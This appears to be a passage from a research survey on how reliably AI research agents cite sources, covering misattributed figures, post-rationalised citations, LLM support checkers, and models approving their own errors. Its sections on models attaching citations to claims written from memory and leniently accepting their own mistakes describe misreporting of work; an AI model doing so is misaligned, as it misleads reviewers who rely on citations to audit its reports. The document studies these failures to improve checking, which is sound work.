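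Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the text around each number and the three best-matching entries, and asked it to label the claims as the annotators had. The table compares the methods on 129 claims not used to tune the checker. Annotators judged 94 of them traceable.

| Method | Claims accepted | Traceable among those accepted | Share of traceable claims found |
|---|---|---|---|
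| Search for the number alone | 127 | 94 (74%) | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
| Checker and Claude both accept | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

Across all the labelled claims, Claude accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers, while the checker accepted only 7 of the 53 unsupported ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as Claude's main weakness, and it is a serious one for anybody who relies on Claude to catch misattribution. But Claude also accepted far more claims overall, and in the table an acceptance from either method was wrong about one time in nine. The two methods made mostly different mistakes, so a verdict they agree on is more reliable than a verdict from either one alone.

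### From experiment files to web pages

These were experiment files from a single benchmark, and a store of web pages differs from them in important ways. One is that a sentence in a report should cite a particular source file, which makes checking easier. A program can look for Allianz's 209% on the cited results page instead of in the whole store, where accidental matches are more likely. This advantage shrinks if the writer groups several citations at the end of a paragraph.

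The checker also relies on labels that programs wrote and deliberately ignores text written for people, which is nearly all that a web archive contains. Matching words would work less well when a report paraphrases or translates its source, or when converting a page to plain text has removed the headings from a table. The 92% success rate may therefore not hold for web pages.

The task in *NumTrace* is closer to writing a research report, because its agents searched 2,163 real documents from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The paper checks separately whether a number matches the cited source and whether it refers to the right company, measure, period, unit and scope. In the answers of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, between 68% and 82% of the faulty claims had a number that matched the source but got at least one of these details wrong. A financial analyst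 who reviewed 152 faulty claims found this error in 86% of them.

That range partly reflects how the benchmark works. Its questions contain deliberate traps, such as group holdings spread over several filings, and it counts correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs as this kind of error. Leaving out most of those cases lowers the range to 54–72%. The agents also used a fixed search procedure without web access, which often failed to find all the evidence.

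The errors made up a much smaller share of all the numbers checked, at 5% to 15%. They affected 1% to 5% of the numbers for ordinary financial statements, where the meaning of a number is mostly printed beside it, and more than half of the numbers for group holdings.

Together, the two studies make it likely that misattribution is a common cause of bad figures in research reports too. Models now copy numbers well, so many of the remaining errors are about what a number refers to. But neither study gives a rate for web research, and the wide gap between ordinary statements and group holdings suggests that the rate depends heavily on the question.

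### How often people misquote their sources

People make the same mistakes, and medical researchers have studied them since the 1980s by comparing statements in journal articles with the sources they cite. In this literature, a "quotation" is any statement with a reference, whether or not it uses the source's words. A major error means that the source doesn't support the statement at all, while a minor one leaves the main point intact. One article mentioned "42 patients", but its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

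*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies of quotation accuracy and found an error rate of 25.4%. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) found a rate of 14.5% across 15 studies. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), an update of the 2015 paper, combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations and found a rate of 16.9%.

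| Review | What it counted | All errors | Major errors | Secondary accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge, 2015 | Errors, mostly per reference | 25.4% | 11.9% | Included where the studies counted them |
| Mogull, 2017 | Errors of content per quotation | 14.5% | About 9% | 10.4%, counted separately |
| Baethge and Jergas, 2025 | Errors per quotation | 16.9% | 8.0% | 5.3%, included |

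The fall from 25.4% to 16.9% reflects a change from calculating the error rate per reference to calculating it per quotation. Articles cite each source 1.56 times on average, so an article with 100 references and 25 errors has an error rate of 25% per reference but only 16% per quotation. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 2015 result per quotation, they got 17.0%, and they found no improvement over about four decades.

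The new figure may be somewhat low. The error rate was 12.7% in the 22 studies for which Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations, and 21.5% in the other 24.

In Jeong's test, which was also in biomedicine, 10.6% to 15.9% of the AI citations did not support their claims, compared with major errors in 8.0% of the quotations in journal articles. This is the best comparison with AI, but it is rough because the two were judged differently. People judged the journal articles, which editors and reviewers had normally already checked, while language models judged the AI answers, mostly from abstracts.

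Human authors also copy a substantial fraction of their citations from other papers without consulting the original, according to an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that *GhostCite* (2026) mentions. A research agent that relies on one article's account of another inherits any mistakes in that account. At the rates Baethge and Jergas found, about one such account in twelve would be unsupported by the original before the agent added any errors of its own. Specialist summaries of regulations may well be more reliable, but nobody seems to have measured them.

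Baethge and Jergas advise authors to read every paper they cite, not to rely on reviews or abstracts when citing original work, and to put each reference directly beside its claim. FS-Researcher's checklists include none of this advice, though it would fit easily. Adding it may not help much unless the agent's compliance is checked, since human authors have had similar advice for years and their error rate has not fallen.

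## Whether the model relied on the source it cites

A post-rationalised citation is one a model attaches to a claim it produced from memory. The citation can pass a check of whether the source supports the claim, even though the model would have written the same sentence if the system had never saved the page.

### How the answer and the citation can come apart

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a one-sentence document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation.

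Whether the model cited a document depended heavily on whether a name in the question, here "Uganda", also appeared in the document. Matching names isn't a bad rule, since a document that mentions Uganda is more likely to be relevant. The model's state when it wrote the answer mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. They conclude that a matching process running alongside the one that produces the answer can determine whether a model cites a document. But they didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so the two processes may overlap more than they suggest.

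### When it matters

A reader who only wants evidence for Allianz's 209% solvency ratio needs a page that gives the figure, no matter when the model read it. Human experts also look up references for things they already know.

An auditor who checks 50 of a report's 500 citations wants to infer whether the other 450 are good. If all 50 are good, that suggests the model reproduces its sources accurately, provided it took its claims from the cited pages. If it wrote from memory, the result mainly suggests that its memory was right on those 50 points. For example, when Allianz publishes a new ratio, a model that writes from memory may give the old one and cite the new results.

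A model's memory also fails on unfamiliar subjects. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) compares search agents on the older BrowseComp test and on 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Without tools, one model answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions within four attempts, but no model reached 2% on the new ones. With web search, GPT-5.4 scored 72.1% on BrowseComp and 43.2% on the new questions, and the other ten models scored between 14 and 36 points lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp. People solved about 30% of each set, so the new questions weren't simply harder. The questions have short answers, so the results show how much agents rely on memory but not how many of their citations are post-rationalised.

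### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues devised a test for post-rationalised citations in December 2024:

1. A model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words of the answer into another passage, one that the model didn't cite for those words.
3. They ask the question again and see whether the model now cites the doctored passage for the same statement.

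The experiment used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to give cited answers. When the words were planted in a random document, the model cited that document in 12% of cases. It cited the altered passage in 55% of cases when it had already cited that passage for something else, and in 57% when it had judged the passage relevant but hadn't cited it.

The claim in the paper's abstract that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised is too strong. The figure is the share of cases in which the model cited a passage that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, counting only answers that repeated the original statement. It isn't an estimate of how many ordinary citations are post-rationalised.

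In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, they asked who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

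They also ran the same passages without the planted words as a control, and subtracted the rate at which the model still cited them. For a passage the model hadn't originally cited, this rate is zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original input and the model, which always picks the most likely next word, repeats its original answer.

The control makes a large difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If any citation of the passage counts, the model cited it in 79% to 90% of the runs with planted words but in 100% of the runs without them, so the high rate doesn't show that planting led to the citations. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the sentence in question, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points.

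The table shows how often the citation moved to a previously uncited passage. The last three columns show results for search agents that other researchers trained from the same Qwen model. The training rewarded correct final answers and, for R-Search, steps of the search as well.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
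| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Qwen model's result on questions about Wikipedia as one citation in seven. This fits NQ and HAGRID but not QAMPARI, where the rate was one in eleven. RAGTruth uses other web pages and gets longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which of these differences explains its low rate.

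Rewarding correct answers brought no clear improvement. Eleven of the twelve differences between an agent and the original model could be due to chance, and in the twelfth, R-Search did three points worse on RAGTruth. But the study could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more. It would probably have missed a drop in the rate from 14% to 10%, and on RAGTruth the rate was too low to fall by seven points. All four models were also small, and the agents, which were trained to search for themselves, had to work from five supplied passages.

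### What a moved citation proves

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another explanation for their results. The planted words meant that the plot summary did contain part of the answer, and the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages. The model may have been following that instruction, though poorly, when it cited the plot summary. They didn't check any cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits. The prompt also allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so a model that had used the passage about Ledger and found matching words elsewhere couldn't cite both.

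The test also doesn't show where the answer came from. The model could have taken Ledger's name from the right passage in both runs and chosen the citation by matching words. It would then have used the original source both times, even though it cited a different passage the second time. A change in citation is evidence that wording affects which passage the model cites. That is a good reason to distrust citations as a record of how a model worked, but it doesn't prove that the model didn't use the original source.

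The test can also miss cases where the model didn't rely on the source it cites. A model that answers from memory and then carefully picks the best supporting passage would ignore four stray words and keep the same citation.

Citations can also change by chance on systems that don't give the same answer twice. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how the presentation of documents affects citations, found that regenerating an answer changed whether it cited a given document in 15% of 120 cases. A planting test on such a system needs repeated runs without planted words to measure this ordinary variation, which would otherwise be counted as post-rationalisation.

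### Changing a fact instead

Wallat and colleagues also proposed a more direct condition, though they didn't test it. If a model relies on a document, changing the relevant fact in the document should change the answer, or at least the evidence the model uses. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested this in *Cited but Unused*. They took a number that appeared in both an answer and the retrieved passages, usually a date, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, and one that repeated the original had answered from memory. In one case, the model wrote that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 and cited two passages that had been altered to give 1866.

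Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest (14 billion parameters). It was 15.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, between 89% and 100% of the answers from memory still carried a citation.

The rates depend on how far the altered date is from the true one. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, the rate was 4.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 8.5% for the largest. When they moved dates by 120 to 200 years, the rates were 16.3% and 17.6%. Rejecting a date that is 150 years off is arguably good judgement, so the lower figures are better estimates of reliance on memory. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave a more useful answer, which included both the altered date and an objection to it. One such answer put the last season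 of *Jersey Shore* in 2029 and added that the source might contain an error.

Small oversights can distort this kind of test. At first, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the year. When they corrected this and dropped questions that contained the number, the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

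They also found that automatic support checkers did no better than chance at identifying answers the model had given from memory. They explain that post-rationalised citations agree with their claims, so a support check has nothing to detect. That is true of ordinary pages, but in this experiment they had removed the true number from every passage. A good checker should have detected that a passage dated 1866 doesn't support 1037. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the small checkers they used than about support checks in general.

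### Larger models

Despite the rise with size, one test suggests that current models mostly use the sources they are given. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested models on 450 questions, each with a one-sentence document that contradicted the usual answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the document 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. On a subset of 100 questions, all five models in the study followed it essentially 100% of the time when told to use only the document. The test didn't involve citations, and a single blunt sentence is easier to follow than a folder of long web pages.

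Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the contradicting document less often when the conversation already contained the model's own answer (85.1% and 84.0% of the time, respectively), while Gemini's rate hardly changed. Models followed the document least often on well-known facts. Claude did so on 71.7% of the best-known third of questions, compared with 95.3% of the most obscure third.

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, found a similar effect with wrong answers. They gave models passages containing the right answer, with or without the model's own earlier mistake in the conversation. For Nemotron, an open model with 30 billion parameters, a confidently stated mistake lowered accuracy by 16.1 points.

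A simpler check is to ask the model whether it used the document or its own knowledge. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answer that question. On simple facts, swapping the document after the model had answered never changed what it said about its source, while transplanting the internal state it had built up while answering changed this every time. What the model says about its source therefore depends on that stored state rather than on rereading the document.

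This is encouraging, but the trace might record only that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. Afendulev and colleagues also kept only the runs in which the model's unedited reply was the expected one, so they can't say how often such replies are right. In a deep research system, the trace is usually gone by the time anyone asks about it, and an agent that opens a note from an earlier session has only the note's text.

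### Notes that begin as memories

*Thomson* (2026) describes a system whose writer has no tools but, like FS-Researcher's Report Writer, can still draw on its training. A strict instruction to use only the notes probably helps a good deal, but nobody has shown that it works as well over a long report as for a single sentence.

The note can also be post-rationalised. An agent may start with a figure it remembers, search for a page that confirms it, and write a note citing that page. Even if the writer then relies entirely on the note, the claim still came from the agent's memory. *LiveBrowseComp* suggests that agents often search in this order. In tests of four open models, more than half of the search queries started from the model's own ideas rather than anything it had retrieved. When a search found evidence for the right answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than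 a third of the time.

Starting from a hunch is a normal way to do research, and it does no harm if the agent drops the hunch when the page contradicts it. The experiments with earlier answers suggest that dropping a hunch gets harder once the agent has written it down. It would be sensible to have agents open a page before drafting the note, and to keep remembered figures out of outlines and to-do lists.

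### Testing a store of notes with an altered file

The same idea can test a whole knowledge base. Nobody appears to have published such a test on a system with cited notes, but it wouldn't be hard to run. For Allianz's 209%, it could go like this:

1. Copy the folder of source files before the agent writes any notes.
2. In the copy, change 209% to 206% wherever it appears, including titles and tables. Change the underlying capital figures to match, or the agent could divide one by the other and get 209% again.
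3. Switch off web access and have the agent write its notes from the altered files.
4. Have the writer produce the report from those notes, and compare the figures.

| Note | Report | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 206% | 206% | Both steps followed the file |
| 209% | 209% | The note came from memory, or a file still contains the old figure |
| 206% | 209% | The writer used its memory instead of the note |
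| 209% | 206% | The writer opened the source file and corrected the note |
| 206%, with a warning | 206%, with a warning | The agent followed the file and noticed the conflict |

If the note and the report both give 209%, the writer may have copied the figure from the note or remembered it independently. Changing only the note and running the writer again would show which happened.

The test needs many facts, small and plausible changes, and several runs on the unaltered files to show how much the report varies without any changes. Adding invented insurers whose results pages have the same layout would also help, since no model can remember their ratios. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs factual and fictitious documents in this way, building both from the same templates. If the system reproduced 99% of the invented insurers' figures but only 90% of the altered real ones, the gap would be a rough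 estimate of memory's influence.

The test would measure how often the system's reports would have changed if a cited page had been different. An auditor needs that rate to assess the citations nobody has opened. It wouldn't show whether the model relied on the page for any one citation, because a figure that is both on the page and in the model's memory could have come from either.

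## How citations can be checked before readers rely on them

A report written from cited notes can go through five checks before anyone relies on it. Programs can run the first two on every citation in seconds, language models can run the next two for a small fee, and the last takes a person several minutes per claim. Suppose a report contains the sentence "Milking robots raise milk yields by 9%", and the note behind it cites the invented survey of Bavarian dairy farms.

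| Check | Who or what runs it | What it catches | What still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the path lead to a saved file? | Program | A citation to a file that nobody saved | A survey of different farms, or a saved error page |
| Does the quotation occur in the file? | Program | Words that aren't on the page | A genuine quotation without its caveats |
| Does the file support the note? | LLM judge | A note that gives the 9% to farms with fewer than 40 cows | A false figure on the page itself |
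| Do the notes support the sentence? | LLM judge | "Raise yields", when the note reports only a difference between farms | An error that was already in the note |
| Does a person agree? | Someone with the file open | Some of what the judge missed | Whatever that person misreads |

Merging the third and fourth checks by comparing the sentence directly with the file can catch both kinds of error, but it doesn't show whether the note or the sentence needs repair. Running only the fourth check is worse, because it passes a sentence that accurately repeats a false note.

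### What programs can settle

The path check takes a few lines of code, and urlhealth does a similar job for live links. The quotation check should match every word and digit but ignore line breaks and the difference between straight and curly quotation marks, which often change when software converts a page to text. For figures without a quotation, a program like the one Alfaqeeh and colleagues built can compare the words around a number with the labels in the source. All of these checks take little enough computing to repeat after every edit, much as the Error Book does for broken links in a wiki.

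References that a report copies from inside a saved page need a different check. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests programs and language models on 2,526 bibliography entries, some correct and some with faults such as an invented title under real authors' names. The test covers only the accuracy of a reference's details, not whether the source supports the claim.

The table gives results for some of the checkers. The last column applies their error rates to a collection in which 2% of references are faulty, a share Kim and colleagues consider realistic for conference submissions.

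| Checker | Faulty entries caught | Sound entries wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right, if 2% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of the document's identifier | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |

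Of 1,000 such references, 20 are faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch 18 of them but also flag 158 of the 980 sound ones, so only about one flag in ten would be correct. Database searches raised GPT-5.1's catch rate without making its flags more reliable. Kim and colleagues found that the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although no database is complete.

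They got much better results by running their own rule-based program first and passing only its uncertain cases to a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this method caught 99.0% of faulty entries and wrongly flagged 3.7% of sound ones. But they developed the program alongside the benchmark and treat this result as an upper bound.

Asking a model whether a reference looks valid can be very unreliable. *GhostCite* tested 13 models on 100 references, half of them invalid, and their average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The only model that scored above 50% rejected all 50 invalid references, but also 44 of the 50 valid ones.

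### How accurate judges of support are

Raw agreement with people can make a judge look better than it is. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a judge that decides whether cited works are real. On a first sample of 50 citations, it agreed with a person 96% of the time, but a judge that always answered "real" would have scored 88%. On a larger and harder sample, the judge scored 71.9%, and always answering "real" would have scored 54.6%. The same problem affects judges that decide whether a source supports a claim, since most citations in a decent report are sound.

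It is better to measure separately how many sound citations a checker accepts and how many unsupported ones it catches. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for five checkers on 208 human-labelled pairs of scientific claims and passages.

| Checker | Sound citations accepted | Unsupported citations caught |
|---|---|---|
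| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained for this task | 90% | 54% |
| The checker from OpenScholar, a literature review system | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS, a widely used scoring tool | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, a small entailment model | 25% | 97% |

None of the five checkers did well on both counts. When Goo and colleagues ran them on the same set of AI-written answers, the share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker. Three of the checkers agreed on most of the citations they accepted, but another accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that one flagged. Two checkers can also report nearly the same total while disagreeing on individual claims. Chaganti compared two on 9,226 cited claims and found that one rated 51% as supported and the other 52%, but they gave the same verdict on only 74.9%.

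A team can make its checker stricter by raising the score at or below which it flags a citation. Goo and colleagues set this threshold using citations that people have labelled as unsupported. With 99 such examples and a target of catching 90% of unsupported citations, they would set the threshold at the 90th-lowest score among the examples. If new unsupported citations resemble the examples, this rule catches each one with a probability of at least 90%, whatever the distribution of scores.

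That condition is hard to meet. Their examples paired claims with irrelevant passages from the same paper, which are fairly easy to reject. When they applied the threshold to claims whose cited passages were on topic but didn't support them, it caught only 37% of them. Misattributed claims in a knowledge base are mostly of this kind, so a team should calibrate its checker on errors from its own reports.

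Newer models do better, though they still make many errors. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models could tell if web evidence supported a claim, refuted it or did neither. The 1,738 claims came from AI answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media, and human annotators labelled each one. When given a long extract from the right page, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 matched the human label about three times in four. Sonnet 5 was right on 77% of side details but only 67% of the claims that directly answered the question.

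The table shows how the scores changed with the models' input, which included the claim and its date in every row. The score is the average F1 over the three labels, with a maximum of 1. LLM-jp-4 is a small open model.

| What else the model saw | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | LLM-jp-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.557 | 0.593 | 0.474 |
| The passage that decides the question | 0.776 | 0.761 | 0.741 |
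| Up to 6,000 characters around that passage | 0.716 | 0.726 | 0.675 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.705 | 0.707 | 0.618 |
| The deciding passage, the original question and the whole answer | 0.714 | 0.750 | 0.370 |

All three models did best when given only the deciding passage, which supports storing exact quotations. But human annotators had picked these passages, and an agent may choose less well, so the judge should also receive the surrounding paragraphs.

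The last row shows the risk of giving the judge the whole report. When LLM-jp-4 was shown the full answer, the share of claims it labelled as supported rose from 54% to 93%, even though it was told to judge only the one claim. Niwa and colleagues suspect that small models treat the surrounding text as evidence.

In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a judge that sorted citation failures into categories agreed closely with human annotators, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.79 to 0.88. The figure was 0.82 in *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which covers Chinese legal reports. *GANDR* (2026) compares a checker of legal answers with two law-trained annotators. The checker caught 87.5% of the claims that needed attention, and 80.2% of its flags were correct. The sample had far more faulty claims than a normal report, where a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

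*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found the same pattern with a different automatic checker. Where two human annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

Missing information is particularly hard to detect. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models notice a missing premise in a chain of reasoning. Models caught 31% of the omissions when asked generally to find errors and 79% when the request listed types of error, with false alarms at 20% in both cases. Asking specifically about omissions raised the catch rate to 90% but also raised false alarms to 50%. A dropped caveat in a note is a similar fault, so a judge should probably have a separate question about caveats.

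### An example with 200 claims

Suppose a report makes 200 claims and cites sources that don't support 50 of them. A checker catches 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 15 of the 150 supported claims. People must then review 55 claims. The other 145 pass, and 10 of those (6.9%) are unsupported.

That is an improvement on the original 25%. At four minutes per claim, reviewing 55 claims takes about 3 hours 40 minutes, compared with more than 13 hours for all 200. But the result depends heavily on the catch rate. If the checker caught only 37% of the unsupported claims, as in the harder test by Goo and colleagues, it would miss about 31, and nearly 19% of the claims that passed would be unsupported.

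If the checker's error rates stay the same, a larger share of its flags will be wrong in a report with fewer unsupported claims. If only 10 of the 200 claims were unsupported, it would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag 19 supported claims. Reviewers would then spend most of their time clearing supported claims, and they might start to approve flagged claims without reading them.

Reviewers who read only the flagged claims also won't find the errors the checker missed. In the original example, a random sample of 30 of the 145 passed claims would have a 91% chance of including at least one of the 10 bad ones. Reviewers could also plant errors, for instance by swapping the citations of two notes on the same subject, and count how many the checker finds.

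### When a model approves its own notes

In FS-Researcher, the agent that writes the notes also fills in the checklist used to approve them. If it misread a page the first time, it may well misread it again.

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can be more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged its own answers in a new session. They accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Jin and colleagues then had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how hard each error was to spot, the odds that a model accepted an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was its own. At the low end of that range, a model that accepts half of the other models' errors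 would accept about 70% of its own.

Answering the question again without seeing the first answer didn't help much either. In 79.0% of cases, the model repeated the same error or a compatible one. Comparing a sentence with a text is easier than reading a scan, so these rates shouldn't carry over directly to citations, but they suggest that a new session alone won't make the check independent.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. According to the logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the pieces. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not find significantly fewer, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a good reviewer. The much cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash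 did no better than the original model.

Song works alone, and the records of the same-model reviews don't include the raw output. The errors were planted, so the experiment also didn't test whether a model overlooks its own mistakes, which is where a different model should help most.

Research on whether judges favour their own writing is less conclusive. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than the other judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. *GAUGE* (2026) found that a Claude judge gave Claude agents an extra 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, though the agents' ranking hardly changed. In *K-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol placed Luna, a related model, second of nine, while the two judges from other companies placed it fourth.

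*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) cites a study of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own output and nine marked it down. It also cites evidence that strong judges often prefer their own answers because those answers are right. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting errors in its own mathematics. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's answers, so the errors in Gemini's answers may have been harder to find.

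A model that checks answers for unsupported claims can appear to favour its own answers partly because it is lenient with all of them. In a small pilot, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 reported unsupported additions at a rate of 0.25 in its own answers and 0.26 in those of a Llama model. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 reported rates of 0.56 for Haiku's answers and 0.41 for Llama's. By Sonnet's count, Haiku missed many additions in both sets, and somewhat more in its own.

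The case for a second model is therefore reasonable but limited. The checker's measured catch rate should matter more than which company made it. If two checkers are equally good, it makes sense to choose the one that didn't write the notes.

### What people add, and what they cost

Human verdicts are the standard for all these tests, but people disagree too. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), an automatic filter picked out doubtful cases from fact-checking benchmarks, and five of the researchers reviewed them. The reviewers agreed on only 52.4% of the cases, and each case took about four minutes. People agree more often on ordinary claims. When Niwa and colleagues gave two new annotators 50 claims with the deciding passages, both matched the original label on 94% of the claims.

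The original labels cost about $7.50 per claim, with three professional annotators searching up to ten web pages for evidence. At that price, auditing all 200 claims in the report would cost $1,500, and reviewing only the 55 flagged claims would cost about $410.

A human reviewer is most useful for judgments that the instructions don't settle. Someone has to decide whether "raise yields" is an acceptable summary of a survey, whether a missing caveat changes the conclusion, and whether the source deserves any trust. None of the four automatic checks assesses whether a source is trustworthy.

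### A proposal for measuring auditability

In February 2026, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, in *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), proposed four measures of how easily someone can audit a research agent's report:

- *Coverage* is the share of claims with a complete recorded path back to a source.
- *Soundness* is the share of claim-and-citation pairs in which the source entails the claim, which is close to citation accuracy.
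- *Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts between the sources that the report discloses.
- *Audit effort* is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim, given the recorded path and the sources.

They want the agent to store this information as a graph whose nodes are sources, reasoning steps and claims. Each link is labelled as supporting, contradicting, refining or being a prerequisite. In the dairy example, a Dutch trial that found no effect would have a "contradicts" link to the claim that robots raise yields, instead of being summarized with a phrase like "results vary".

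The third measure is the most valuable addition, because citation accuracy and recall don't cover it. It is also the hardest to calculate, since someone must first find every conflict among the sources. The proposal illustrates the measures with a constructed example of four sources and three claims, but doesn't show that graphs reduce audit effort in practice.

Rasheed and colleagues also call a system auditable only if checking a report takes far less effort than producing it. This is a strange standard for AI reports, which are quick to produce. FS-Researcher's average run took about 14 minutes, while a person who spent four minutes on each of the roughly 190 claim-and-citation pairs in a GPT-5 report would need more than 12 hours. It would be fairer to compare the checking time with the time a person would need to do the research from scratch.

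### ScientistOne's chain of evidence

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that carries out computing experiments and writes papers about them. It puts several of these checks into the writing process:

1. A model drafts the argument and tags each factual claim with its evidence, such as a line in an experiment log or an entry in the bibliography.
2. A program checks that the evidence exists and that the reported scores match the recorded ones.
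3. A second step looks for overclaims, contradictions and missing comparisons, and a third rewrites the draft. The cycle repeats until the draft stops improving.
4. The system writes the paper section by section from the corrected draft.
5. A verifier compares each claim in the paper with its tagged evidence, and a model corrects or removes the claims that fail.

Meng and colleagues audited 15 papers from this system and 15 from each of four others. They could compare reported scores for only 12 papers per system, because one task depended on hardware speed.

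| Audit result | ScientistOne | The four other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Invented references | 0 of 337 | 0% to 20.9% |
| Reported scores that could be reproduced | 12 of 12 | 5 to 11 of 12 |
| Papers whose method matched the code | 14 of 15 | 3 to 12 of 15 |

These results are impressive, though the people who built the system also designed the audit. Sakana's AI Scientist-v2, one of the other systems, also had no invented references among its 159. It too took its references from database results, which suggests that records of retrieval can prevent invented references without a claim verifier. The audit checked only whether cited works exist, not whether they support the sentences that cite them, although the verifier in the builders' own system compares such claims with abstracts.

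A further check traced the numbers in ScientistOne's papers to its experiment logs. Of 639 numerical claims, 627 (98.1%) matched the tagged log line, and most of the 12 failures were mistakes by the program that extracted the numbers. The check allowed differences of up to 5%, so a reported 209% would match a logged 200%. It also compared only the numbers, so a correct figure with the wrong label could pass.

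The one paper that failed the method check had been through the whole process. It described "LLM-guided evolutionary search", but the code contained no calls to a language model. The system's verifier uses evidence tags, but the system strips them from the finished paper, so readers can't use them.

### Whether readers open citations

Most people rarely look at citations in everyday use. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb et al., 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, participants clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. Many of those searches were probably trivial, and the study counted only the first three sources.

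Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Even with that instruction, the highest rates for any system were about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking on them. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

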